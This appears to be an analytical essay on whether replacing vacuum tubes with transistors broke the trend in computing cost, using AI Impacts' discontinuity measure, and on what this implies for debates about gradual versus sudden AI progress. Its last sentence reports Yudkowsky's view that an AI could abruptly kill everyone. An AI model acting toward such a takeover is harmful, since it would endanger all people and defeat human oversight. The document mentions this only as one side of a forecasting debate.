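The first transistor radio to go on sale, the Regency TR-1, followed in October 1954. It had four transistors and cost $49.95. At the $20 apiece usually quoted for the period, the transistors alone would have cost $80, so the makers must have paid much less. Radios could also use slower transistors than computers needed, so any single price for "the transistor" is misleading.

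The TR-1 was an expensive radio for its day, and people bought it because it fitted in a pocket. That counts against the suggestion that transistors suddenly made radios cheaper, at least at first. The immediate change was in size and battery life, which a graph of radios per dollar would not show.

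## How large a jump would count as a discontinuity

IBM's 7090 gave customers about four times as much computing per dollar of rent as the tube machine it replaced, and about 24 times as much per kilowatt-hour. Whether these gains count as sudden depends on how fast computers were already improving. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived, and looks for jumps of at least ten years. The best estimates for the switch to transistors range from zero to three years on cost, and the 7090 was about five years early on energy.

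### Turning a gain into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity in years. Researchers estimate how fast something was improving before the new data point, calculate how long the latest gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that passed since the previous point. Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

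For an exponential trend, the formula is

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\ln F}{g} - t,$$

where $F$ is the factor by which the new point exceeds the last one, $g$ is the earlier logarithmic growth rate and $t$ is the number of years between the two points. If $F$ instead measures how far the new point lies above the trend line for its own date, the discontinuity is simply $\ln F / g$.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large". The growth rate $g$ is in the denominator, so the gain needed to reach either threshold rises very steeply with the pace of earlier progress:

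| Earlier trend | Yearly rate | Jump needed for 10 years | Jump needed for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computation before 1945 | 0.6% | 1.06-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Cost of computation, 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 9-fold | 2.4 billion-fold |
| Cost of computation, 1945–1955 | 45% | 90-fold | 3.5 × 10¹⁹-fold |
| Computations per kWh, 1946–1958 | 51% | 170-fold | 2 × 10²²-fold |

A large discontinuity in the cost of computation was practically impossible in 1955. Nordhaus's graph covers 160 years of falling costs and spans only fifteen powers of ten. Even a device that made computing 50 times cheaper overnight would have been less than nine years ahead of the trend, so it wouldn't have counted as a moderate discontinuity.

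Much smaller gains count as discontinuities on a slow trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend. A fivefold gain in computing power per dollar in 1955 would have been 3.6 years ahead of its trend.

The 400-year figure also depends on the choice of curve. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the size of Royal Navy warships, which grew faster than exponentially. If the trend follows that acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The group normally considers only linear and exponential trends unless the data very clearly follow another curve, and it leans towards exponential when in doubt.

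Researchers separately judge whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. This matters for the arrival of electronic computers, because the size of that jump depends on an uncertain earlier trend. The typical machine of the 1940s was 3.6 times cheaper per unit of computing power than the typical one of 1900–1939. At Nordhaus's pre-war rate of 0.6 percent a year, that gain equals 213 years of progress, or nearly 190 after subtracting the time between the two groups of machines. But Moravec's thousandfold improvement from 1900 to 1940 implies a rate of 17 percent a year, at which the same gain would take only seven years and there would be no discontinuity.

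If there was no earlier progress, $g$ is zero and the formula gives infinitely many years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside cases where a quantity goes from zero to something, such as the number of scooters of a new brand. The number of components in a package has a similar problem, because it was always one before chips.

### The switch to transistors in years

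The table applies the formula to the main comparisons between tube and transistor machines. The first three rows and the last use the rates from the tube years, 45 percent for cost and 51 percent for energy. The other two rows use the earlier rate from the same series.

| Comparison | Gain | Earlier rate | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, Zuse Z22 to Z23 | 6.2-fold | 45% | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
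| Computing per dollar, IBM 704 to PDP-1 | 12-fold | 45% | 5.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Computing per dollar of rent, IBM 709 to 7090 | 4-fold | 45% | 3.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computing per dollar, median machine of the 1950s to the 1960s | 23-fold | 39% | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Scientific computing for a fixed rent, 1959 to 1962 (Knight) | 8-fold | 34% | 6.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Computations per kWh, IBM 709 to 7090 | 24-fold | 51% | 6.2 | 1 | 5 |

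The second row favors the transistor, because the PDP-1 was exceptionally good value for 1960. Knight's data give the largest figure for cost, but anything from about one year to five is consistent with his standard errors. So someone who extended the trend in 1958 would have been wrong by a few years at most about how much computing a dollar would soon buy.

None of these rows is quite what AI Impacts would calculate, since it tracks the best known performance at each date, and these rows compare pairs of machines, medians or fitted curves. The difference matters most for energy. Koomey and colleagues' hundredfold figure for 1959 to 1961 compares the most and least efficient computers of the same year, so it doesn't show a bigger jump than the 24-fold gain from the 709 to the 7090. A discontinuity depends on how far the best machine moved ahead of the previous best, and a few very inefficient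 computers can widen the spread without changing that.

Even a true hundredfold jump would fall just short of the ten-year threshold. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958, and at that pace the jump would equal about nine years of progress (ln 100 / 0.513). At the slower average pace for 1946 to 2009, it would equal 10.4 years, but that average includes decades of data from after the switch, and the measure uses only the trend up to the new point.

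A discontinuity of more than ten years is more likely in a measure that had been improving slowly. Transistors cut the power used by a single logic gate about tenfold. If that power had previously been falling by 5 percent a year (an invented figure), the switch would have equalled about 46 years of progress at that rate. The efficiency of whole computers was rising far faster than 5 percent a year, partly because the computers were getting faster.

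### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the measure to 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of pyramids to the strength of chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Only ten events caused discontinuities that were large and robust, affecting 12 of the trends.

AI Impacts asked for examples of sudden progress, offered a bounty for them, and investigated the ones that looked promising. The trends it studied are therefore not typical, and it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are. None of the 21 case studies covers computing hardware, so the survey is useful here only as a comparison.

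The results differ by the kind of measure. AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are single good qualities such as a ship's size, from performance measures, which are closer to what a product is for.

| Kind of measure | Trends | At least one discontinuity of 10 years | At least one of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
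| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Computing power per dollar is closer to a performance measure than to a feature. The table suggests that such measures jump less often, but six trends is a small sample, and the researchers chose both the trends and the categories.

Some of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way without stopping. The plane that did so in 1919 was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, and AI Impacts counts the flight as 351 years of progress in sending a military payload across the ocean. By comparison, the 7090's fourfold gain per dollar of rent equalled about three years of progress, before subtracting the year between the 709 and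 the 7090.

### Nuclear explosives and telecommunications

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a large discontinuity. For about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram rose only from about half that of TNT to twice it, as AI Impacts reports. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. Using these rounded numbers, the earlier rate is $\ln 4 / 1{,}000$, or 0.14 percent a year, and the jump is 2,250-fold, which gives

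$$\frac{\ln 2{,}250}{0.00139} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in explosive power per unit weight. A jump of the same size in computing power per dollar in 1955 would have equaled 17 years of progress, which is only a moderate discontinuity.

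The case study found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence is weak. So, as with the transistor, the jump was larger on a physical measure than on cost. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones.

Telecommunications is a closer parallel to computing, because performance improved quickly while engineers changed the underlying technology more than once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) examined bandwidth times distance for all technologies from 1840 to 2015, the same measure for optical fibre alone, and total transatlantic bandwidth from 1956 to 2018. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them, even though optical fibre replaced copper in new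 transatlantic cables during the 1980s. According to a 2023 note, the page contains uncorrected errors that probably don't affect this conclusion.

The result may depend partly on the choice of curve. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who generally expects smooth progress, said he would not have chosen AI Impacts' double exponential curve before seeing the data. He had some sympathy for the criticism that AI Impacts had found a line that makes progress look smooth.

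The choice of measure matters even more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend, because the alternative was a ship that took over a week. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so the ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

### How often technologies jump

A survey of likely jumps can't show how common jumps are. To estimate that, the forecaster Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about sudden progress. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 had a discontinuity or possible discontinuity that was "big", which gives the estimate of 24 percent.

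This method can include technologies that have no good numerical record, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement. Sempere warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. The 24 percent also can't be compared with AI Impacts' figures, because "big" isn't defined in years. Sempere guessed that a third of the big discontinuities would prove large and robust on closer study, which would leave 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent.

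A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey thought that the guess of a third could be too low or too high. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three, which suggests a slightly higher fraction. But some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many technologies, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to settle it, which seems right.

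Both estimates cover a technology's whole history. Shah thought 24 percent was a reasonable chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field, but noted that the chance at any particular moment must be much lower. Sempere's rough figures imply about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or 1 percent per decade. The lack of one in the cost of computation between 1955 and 1965 is therefore unsurprising. A decade in which an industry replaces its basic component may be riskier than most, but Sempere's sample doesn't provide a separate rate for such decades.

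### Sempere and Shah on the transistor

Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) marks the transistor as a "Maybe" for discontinuity and the possible discontinuity as big. It is the only "Maybe" among the twelve entries marked big, and removing it would lower the estimate from 24 to 22 percent. The entry attributes the possible discontinuity to the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor), which came later than the transistors that first replaced vacuum tubes.

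Sempere's reason was that the MOSFET was the first transistor suitable for integrated circuits and that it started Moore's Law. This is wrong, because the first integrated circuits used bipolar transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*. The number of components on a chip was already growing quickly before MOSFETs were common.

Shah disputed the entry in the comments on the 2021 conversation about technology forecasting and gradualism. Citing Wikipedia, he said the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the bipolar transistor, and its benefits took much more work to realise. It was a twentieth of the size by the 1990s, decades after its invention. Shah asked which measure had jumped.

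Other accounts support Shah on the early MOSFET. EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 3* reports that it was 100 times slower than a bipolar transistor and that its electrical behaviour drifted unpredictably with time and temperature. The Computer History Museum reports that manufacturers had fixed the reliability problems by the early 1970s, more than ten years after the MOSFET was invented.

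Sempere's best answer was to a different critic, who had argued that anything can look continuous with enough archive work and hindsight. Sempere conceded that MOSFETs were worse in their first years, but said they were substantially better for miniaturisation. He added that transistors were also better than triodes, the basic type of amplifying tube, and that anyone who overlooked enough detail could probably find something continuous there too.

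Shah has the stronger case on the MOSFET. A device that starts out behind and slowly overtakes its rival doesn't produce a jump, however important it becomes. If the MOSFET and the bipolar transistor were the same size in 1960, a twentyfold advantage by 1990 would mean that the MOSFET shrank about 10 percent a year faster. That could change the slope of a trend, but it would not put any single year far ahead of it. Sempere could reply that a technology's eventual importance matters more than its first few years, but that isn't what AI Impacts means by "discontinuity".

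Most of this exchange is about one kind of transistor replacing another. Sempere says only that transistors were better than tubes, without giving a measure or a date. According to the database, the boundaries of the technology are also unclear, because triodes do a similar job. Its entry for radio lists the doubtful jump in price when transistors replaced tubes, but hearing aids, which were among the first products to use transistors, are marked "probably not".

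## Why a new device need not change the trend

The switch to transistors put the cost of computation at most about three years ahead of its earlier trend, although a transistor logic gate used only about a tenth of the power of a tube one. A late start, a small share of the machine's cost and slow adoption could each explain why there was no large, sudden drop in costs. Costs then kept falling at roughly the old pace, which needs a different explanation, such as company targets, growing production or growing research budgets.

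### A late start and faster improvement

The transistor of the early 1950s cost more than a tube and gave no clear gain in speed. A new device like that can overtake an older one without causing a jump. As an invented example, suppose computing power per dollar with tubes is 1 in 1954 and doubles every two years, while with transistors it starts at an eighth of that and doubles every year.

| Year | Tubes | Transistors | Best available |
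|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 1956 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1958 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1960 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1962 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 1964 | 32 | 128 | 128 |

The best available machine improves twice as fast after 1960 as before, but its level never leaps, because the two devices are equally good when they cross. A device that starts behind by a factor $h$ draws level after

$$T = \frac{\ln h}{g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}}$$

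years, which here is ln 8 / (0.693 − 0.347), or six.

A new device leaves the trend unchanged only if someone sells it as soon as it matches the old one. If the first transistor computer went on sale in 1962, computing power per dollar would double at once, from 16 to 32, which is two years of progress at the old pace. Something like this happened at IBM, which kept offering the tube-based 709 until it had a transistor machine, the 7090, that gave about four times as much computing per dollar of rent. The 7090 arrived about two years ahead of the trend.

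A late start therefore explains why there was no large jump, but it should also make the trend bend upward. Nordhaus's regression shows no bend in 1955. Knight's figures show faster progress after 1959, but the standard errors are too wide to establish whether the rate changed.

### Successive S-curves

For the old pace to return, the new device's rapid improvement has to fade. Kurzweil's S-curves would do this, since each device improves quickly in mid-life and then levels off. If each one multiplies computing power per dollar by $F$ before its successor takes over, and successors arrive $T$ years apart, the long-run growth rate is

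$$g = \frac{\ln F}{T}.$$

A thousandfold gain every 15 years gives 46 percent a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's rate for 1945 to 1955. The ups and downs within each 15 years don't affect the average. But S-curves don't require $F$ and $T$ to be the same for each device, so a straight long-run line would still need another cause, or luck.

If S-curves were responsible, progress should slow before each switch and speed up after it. The evidence from the 1950s is mixed. Knight's rates for scientific computing follow that pattern, at 32 percent a year in the later 1950s and 69 percent from 1959 to 1962. But the efficiency of tube computers doubled every 1.35 years until 1958, and the cost of computing on them was still falling in 1961, so it's hard to attribute Knight's slow years to tubes reaching their limits.

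The mechanism fits the history of chips better. According to Mollick, manufacturers in the 1970s used at least 11 logic families, which are standard ways of building gates out of transistors. One after another, the families proved to have a flaw that made them unusable above a certain number of components. By the end of the decade, nearly all important chips used MOSFETs, a type of transistor whose early versions had been slow and unreliable. The number of components per chip kept growing throughout.

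Engineers are not very good at predicting where an S-curve will flatten, though. In the late 1970s, chipmakers expected photolithography, the process of printing circuits with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Some firms spent heavily on replacements, but ordinary improvements kept photolithography going for decades.

A long run of S-curves also needs a successor to be ready each time, which is more likely when several candidates are competing. According to History of Computer Communications, the US government funded work on several rivals to the transistor as a replacement for the tube, including two kinds of gas-filled tube and the magnetic amplifier, which switches current using a coil wound on a magnetic core. In 1956 the computer maker Sperry Rand announced fast magnetic amplifiers and predicted that they would make transistors obsolete.

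That forecast was wrong, but it suggests that computers could have kept improving after the late 1950s even if transistors had stayed expensive. We can't know how much, because companies stopped putting much effort into magnetic amplifiers once transistors were winning. The same thing later happened to magnetic-core memory. The computer designer Gordon Bell (1978), in *Technology, Packaging and Manufacturing*, writes that core memory lost to semiconductors because more development work was going into semiconductors. So when one technology improves faster than another, the reason is partly where the money went, and not only the physics.

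### The switch is one part of the machine

Customers bought computers, not switches. If logic circuits make up a share $s$ of a computer's cost and become $k$ times cheaper, the whole machine's cost changes to

$$\frac{\text{new cost}}{\text{old cost}} = 1 - s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

If logic accounts for 30 percent of a machine's cost and a new device cuts the cost of logic tenfold, the machine costs 27 percent less (1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73). A dollar then buys 1.37 times as much computing. When computing per dollar grows at a continuously compounded 45 percent a year, that gain equals about eight months of progress. Even if logic were free, the gain would equal only nine and a half months.

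The 30 percent is an assumption, and it is probably on the high side. The 709's whole processor cost $500,000 in a system that sold for about $2.56 million, or 20 percent of the price. For IBM's System/360 computers of 1964, University of North Dakota's *A Brief History of Computers (Cont.)* gives prices for the processor and memory alone, from $225,000 for the Model 40 to $1.9 million for the Model 75, and adds that input and output equipment typically raised the price by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5. Processor and memory together were therefore typically between 29 and 56 percent of the total. Even at 56 percent, logic would have to be more than half the cost of processor and memory to reach 30 percent of the whole. However, the System/360 dates from after the transition, and logic may have taken a larger share when computers used tubes.

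Memory was the other big expense. The 709 and the 7090 both used magnetic-core memory, at about 80 cents a bit. The Computer History Museum's *IBM1401 FactSheet* gives a cost of about 60 cents a bit for the IBM 1401, a much smaller transistor computer. At that price, the 1401's memory, which held 1,400 to 16,000 characters of 8 bits each, cost about $6,700 to $77,000. Bell writes that cores were the dominant main memory for about 15 years despite several challenges, so one of the most expensive parts of a computer stayed much the same while the switches changed from vacuum tubes to transistors.

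The same formula applies to time if $s$ is the share of the running time that depends on logic, so a faster switch need not speed up the whole machine by the same factor. The 7090 was about five times as fast as the 709 and cost slightly more, but faster logic doesn't explain all of that gain. An addition took two memory cycles on both machines, so faster logic alone would not have shortened it, and the 7090 needed its much faster memory for that.

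The large gain in speed required progress in several parts at once, and those parts don't all improve when the switching device does. This should make the trend for whole machines smoother than the trend for any single part.

The formula can also explain why electricity use did jump. At the Livermore laboratory, power fell from 134 kilowatts to 28 when the 7090 replaced the 709. If every logic gate used a tenth as much power as before, and the two machines had about the same number of gates, then

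$$s = \frac{1 - 28/134}{0.9} \approx 0.88.$$

Logic would have used nearly 90 percent of the 709's power, although the entire processor was only 20 percent of its price. The power figure is rough because the two machines didn't have identical circuits, but the gap is wide enough that even a large error wouldn't close it. This suggests looking for jumps in measures that depend mostly on the part that changed. A part that dominates a measure may not always do so. Koomey and colleagues point out that power supplies, disk drives and network cards also use electricity, and may not become more efficient as quickly as the processor.

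### Tubes and transistors on sale together

Nordhaus's data include both new vacuum-tube computers and new transistor computers from 1956 to 1961. Suppose transistor machines gave four times as much computing per dollar as vacuum-tube machines, and their share of new computers rose steadily from zero to 100 percent over six years. If we average on a logarithmic scale, the switch adds ln 4 / 6, or 23 percentage points, to each year's growth. A trend of 45 percent a year becomes 68 percent for six years and then returns to 45 percent.

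Knight's estimate of 69 percent a year for scientific computing between 1959 and 1962 is close to that rate, though his standard errors are too large for the match to mean much.

Some transistor machines were no better value than some tube machines, so the median didn't have to leap in the year when transistor machines became the majority. In 1960 one transistor computer cost about 225 times as much per unit of computing power as another, so a fourfold advantage over tube machines left plenty of overlap. Some transistor designs were bound to be poor because, as Koomey and colleagues describe, engineers were trying out many ways of building the machines to improve performance and reliability.

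Slow adoption helps explain why Nordhaus's regression and medians look smooth. But it wouldn't smooth out a jump in the best machine on sale, which changes as soon as one company ships something better. It also doesn't help explain why even direct comparisons between good tube and transistor machines show only a few years of progress. The late start and the small share of the cost matter more in those comparisons.

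### Firms that aim at the trend

A steady pace is less surprising if companies are trying to keep to it. Mollick calls Moore's Law a self-fulfilling prophecy because chipmakers came to plan their products around the expected number of components, and so produced the growth they expected. On this account, a better device wouldn't necessarily speed progress up, because firms would use it to reach the next target more easily.

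Most of Mollick's evidence comes from memory chips around 1980. American companies were late with the generation that stored 64K (about 65,000 bits) because they used many new techniques in it to prepare for the 256K generation. Japanese companies improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Costs fell quickly as production grew, so whoever came first could undercut everyone else. By 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

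The episode shows how competition can keep an industry on schedule. Firms lost customers if they fell behind or if they tried to skip ahead and got stuck. Mollick argues that if the American delay had come before Japanese firms entered the market, it would have postponed the whole generation of chips and slowed the trend.

This is good evidence of competition, but weaker evidence that Moore's prediction helped fulfil itself. A company racing to sell a 64K chip needs to know what its rivals are doing, but it doesn't need Moore's graph. Companies more clearly planned around the law in the later industry roadmaps, in which chipmakers and their suppliers set out what each coming generation would require. Mollick lists these roadmaps among the forces that reinforced the trend, but notes that nobody had yet analysed their effect. Targets also have limits, since the roadmaps did not prevent the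 recent slowdown in density growth.

Koomey and colleagues quote a more cynical version from David Liddle, a technology executive, who describes Moore's Law as the rate of improvement that moves the most profit from computer makers to chipmakers. If he is right, chipmakers could have improved their chips faster but chose not to. The American firms' trouble with the 64K chip suggests instead that going faster was hard.

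Whichever version is right, it starts too late to explain the switch to transistors. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) traces his interest in such plots back to at least 1964, when he was writing the first version of the law and executives from leading chip companies were also making projections. By then, new computer designs had been fully transistorized for several years. Even after the 1975 forecast, Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it".

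Computer makers in the 1950s had a different rule, Grosch's law, which held that a machine's power rises with the square of its price. If they set prices to fit this rule, as Knight suspected, that could have hidden a jump, because a company that cut its costs could keep the savings and charge the going rate for the machine's power. But the 7090's price didn't fit the rule. Five times the power should have cost √5, or about 2.2, times as much, but IBM raised the rent by only 23 percent, so its customers got much of the gain straight away.

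### Costs that follow production

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that an aircraft's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. This is Wright's law, and people usually explain it as learning by doing. It could explain a steady pace of progress even if nobody knew about the trend. Under this law, if the total number of computers built grows at a steady exponential rate, their cost also falls at a steady rate, whatever kind of switch they use.

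The mathematics is short. Let cost fall exponentially at a rate $m$ and total production grow exponentially at a rate $r$, so that $C = C_0 e^{-mt}$ and $x = x_0 e^{rt}$. Eliminating time gives

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/r},$$

which is Wright's law. So when production grows exponentially, a cost that follows production and a cost that simply falls with time look the same.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested formulas for how costs fall, using 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium and beer. They fitted each formula to the early part of a cost record, forecast the rest, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with exponential decline over time close behind. The two were hard to tell apart because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every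 case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

To tell whether costs follow Wright's law or time alone, you'd need a technology whose production growth suddenly changed. If Wright's law is right, costs should then fall faster or more slowly, but if only time matters, the rate should stay the same. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this. Their records also cover only 10 to 39 years each, and each technology had to keep the same unit of output throughout, so the study was not designed to show what happens when one device replaces another.

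That leaves open whether to count the production of computers or of switches, which is the most important question for transistors. If engineers learn mainly about building computers, their experience with memory, circuit layout and programming carries over to the new device, and the trend continues. If they learn mainly about making the switches, they have to start again with a new device, but early improvement is fast. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts a device's cost by 20 percent, and factories have made 100 million tubes but only 1 million transistors. Another million of each makes tubes 0.3 percent cheaper and transistors 20 percent cheaper. On this second reading, Wright's law explains why a new device starts out expensive and improves quickly, but it gives no reason to expect the later pace to match the old one.

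It is also unclear whether building more computers made them cheaper or lower prices led companies to sell more. Nagy and colleagues tested a rule based only on each year's output, which represents economies of scale. Its short-term forecasts were slightly worse than those of Wright's law, so accumulated experience seems to have some effect beyond that of scale. Mollick attributes the falling cost of memory chips to economies of scale, not learning.

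### More researchers for the same growth

A steady trend can also conceal a rapidly growing effort to maintain it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind Moore's Law by adding up the research budgets of about 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing by the pay of highly educated workers. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper assumes that transistors per chip grew at a constant 35 percent a year, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

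The size of the rise depends on which research is counted. It is 8-fold if we count only the part of each company's budget that its patents suggest went into semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader definition. It is 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel was only three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

On the simplest reading, an industry that had kept its 1971 research budget would have been increasing transistor counts by only about 2 percent a year (35 / 18) by 2014. That estimate is surely too low. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, as engineers used up the easier ideas sooner. With fewer researchers, more of those ideas would have been left.

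A new device need not restore research productivity, even if it opens up a fresh supply of easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues consider whether new technologies restored it across the US economy, where semiconductors followed electric power and the internal combustion engine. Research productivity still fell 41-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. New technologies may have slowed the decline, but they did not stop it. These figures cover industries as different as farming and film, so they are weak evidence of how the transistor affected computer designers' productivity.

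If the transistor did make ideas easier to find, and companies kept spending as much on research, progress should have accelerated. For the pace to stay constant, firms would have to spend more when progress is hard and less when it is easy. Companies aiming at a target would do that, but there was no target in the 1950s. Alternatively, research budgets might have grown with sales, which again raises the question of whether production drove research or the reverse. Bloom and colleagues' data on chips start in 1971, so they can't settle that question for the transistor.

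### What could have worked in 1955–1965

Direct evidence from the transition supports the late start, the small share of the cost and slow adoption, which together explain the missing jump fairly well. The steady pace is harder to explain. Moore's Law and the roadmaps came too late to have set it, and S-curves alone don't account for a constant rate. Growing production and growing research effort could both have contributed before 1965, but testing this would take yearly counts of computers built and research budgets from the 1950s.

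Part of the trend's apparent steadiness may also be chance. Nordhaus's estimates are imprecise enough that the pace could have changed by a third or more after 1955 without showing up in the regression.

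## Whether the unbroken trend is evidence for gradual progress

The cost of computation fell at about the same rate before and after computer makers adopted transistors. To get from there to the conclusion that AI will advance gradually, you need five premises:

1. Replacing vacuum tubes with transistors was a radical change of technology.
2. It did not break the trend in the cost of computation.
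3. Nobody picked that measure afterwards because it happened to look smooth.
4. Other radical changes of technology usually go the same way.
5. What held for computing hardware will hold for AI.

Someone who gives each of these five claims an independent 80 percent chance of being true should think it only 33 percent likely that all five are true. AI could still advance gradually for other reasons, so a flaw in the argument isn't evidence for sudden progress.

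### Who has used the transistor case

The full argument is a reconstruction. Kurzweil comes closest to making it, because his forecasts of AI rely on a trend that runs through the switch to transistors. But he claims that growth continues and speeds up, not that it comes in small steps. The reader who cited Nordhaus in the comments on the 2021 discussion of gradualism was writing about the MOSFET, not the replacement of vacuum tubes.

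Other people apply the hardware trend to AI without mentioning tubes. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, calls Moore's Law the best historical analogy for the growth of machine intelligence. It adds that exponential growth need not be an explosion, since savings earning 1 percent interest also grow exponentially.

In a 2021 discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and probably the best-known gradualist about AI, says that valuable technology generally takes a lot of work. He calls this an "extremely strong regularity for big industries like ML [machine learning] or semiconductors". His claim is about established industries, so it doesn't show that he makes the transistor argument.

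### A new switch in much the same machine

One could object that the switch to transistors changed the computer only modestly, even though it was a radical physical change to one part. IBM's transistorized 7090 could run programs written for the tube-based 709, and the processor accounted for only about a fifth of the 709's price.

A defender could reply that much new technology arrives this way, inside a product that otherwise stays the same. That may be true, but it weakens the argument for cases where more of the product changes. Transistors caused no large jump in cost partly because switches were a small part of the total cost, so the trend held partly because the change was less radical than it sounds. To apply the case to AI, you would have to know whether the next big change in method will replace one part of an AI system or most of it.

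The evidence is fairly good that the switch to transistors caused no large jump in the trend, and poor that the slope stayed the same. Transistors put the cost of computation at most about three years ahead of its earlier trend, but Nordhaus's estimates are also consistent with the pace of progress having halved or risen by a third.

The missing jump is also less informative than it looks. An observation favours one theory over another only if the first theory made it more likely. Suppose a gradualist sees a 5 percent chance of a ten-year jump when an industry replaces its basic component, and someone who believes in sudden progress sees a 30 percent chance (both numbers are invented). The absence of a jump then favours gradualism by a factor of

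$$\frac{1-0.05}{1-0.30} \approx 1.36,$$

which would raise a person's confidence in gradualism from 50 percent to 58 percent.

Even that is too high for the cost of computation, which was already falling so fast in 1955 that a ten-year jump required a sudden 90-fold drop. Hardly anyone would have given that a 30 percent chance. If someone who believes in sudden progress gives it 8 percent instead, the factor is 1.03, and 50 percent confidence in gradual progress becomes 51 percent.

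### Choosing the graph afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who expects AI to advance suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his objection that the right graph may look gradual in retrospect even when the measures people cared about at the time do not. In a September 2021 exchange with Christiano, he predicted that even after a very abrupt takeoff, somebody could look back, find earlier systems that resembled the final one, and declare that it had precedents.

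One of Sempere's critics argued more generally that enough archive work and hindsight can make anything look continuous. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a new device has a 60 percent chance of causing a jump in any one measure, and a historian can choose among five independent measures. The chance that at least one of them looks smooth is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92 percent. The switch to transistors does offer a choice of measures, since computing per kilowatt-hour rose far more than computing per dollar.

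The remedy is to fix the measure in advance. Cost does well by that standard, because people could have chosen it in 1950 without hindsight. Grosch proposed a rule linking a computer's power to its cost in the late 1940s, and Knight published data on it in 1966, soon after the switch to transistors. Moravec and Kurzweil drew their charts decades later, so they are more open to the charge of choosing the measure in hindsight, but their charts show much the same trend. Hindsight could more easily have influenced smaller choices, such as how many additions to assume for each multiplication.

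Christiano has also proposed measures for AI in advance, such as the amount of computing a system needs for a given task and the quality of its output when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky replied that the first would be cool to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important.

Christiano has also made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky expects the prediction to fail because he thinks economic growth could stay ordinary until an AI abruptly kills everyone.

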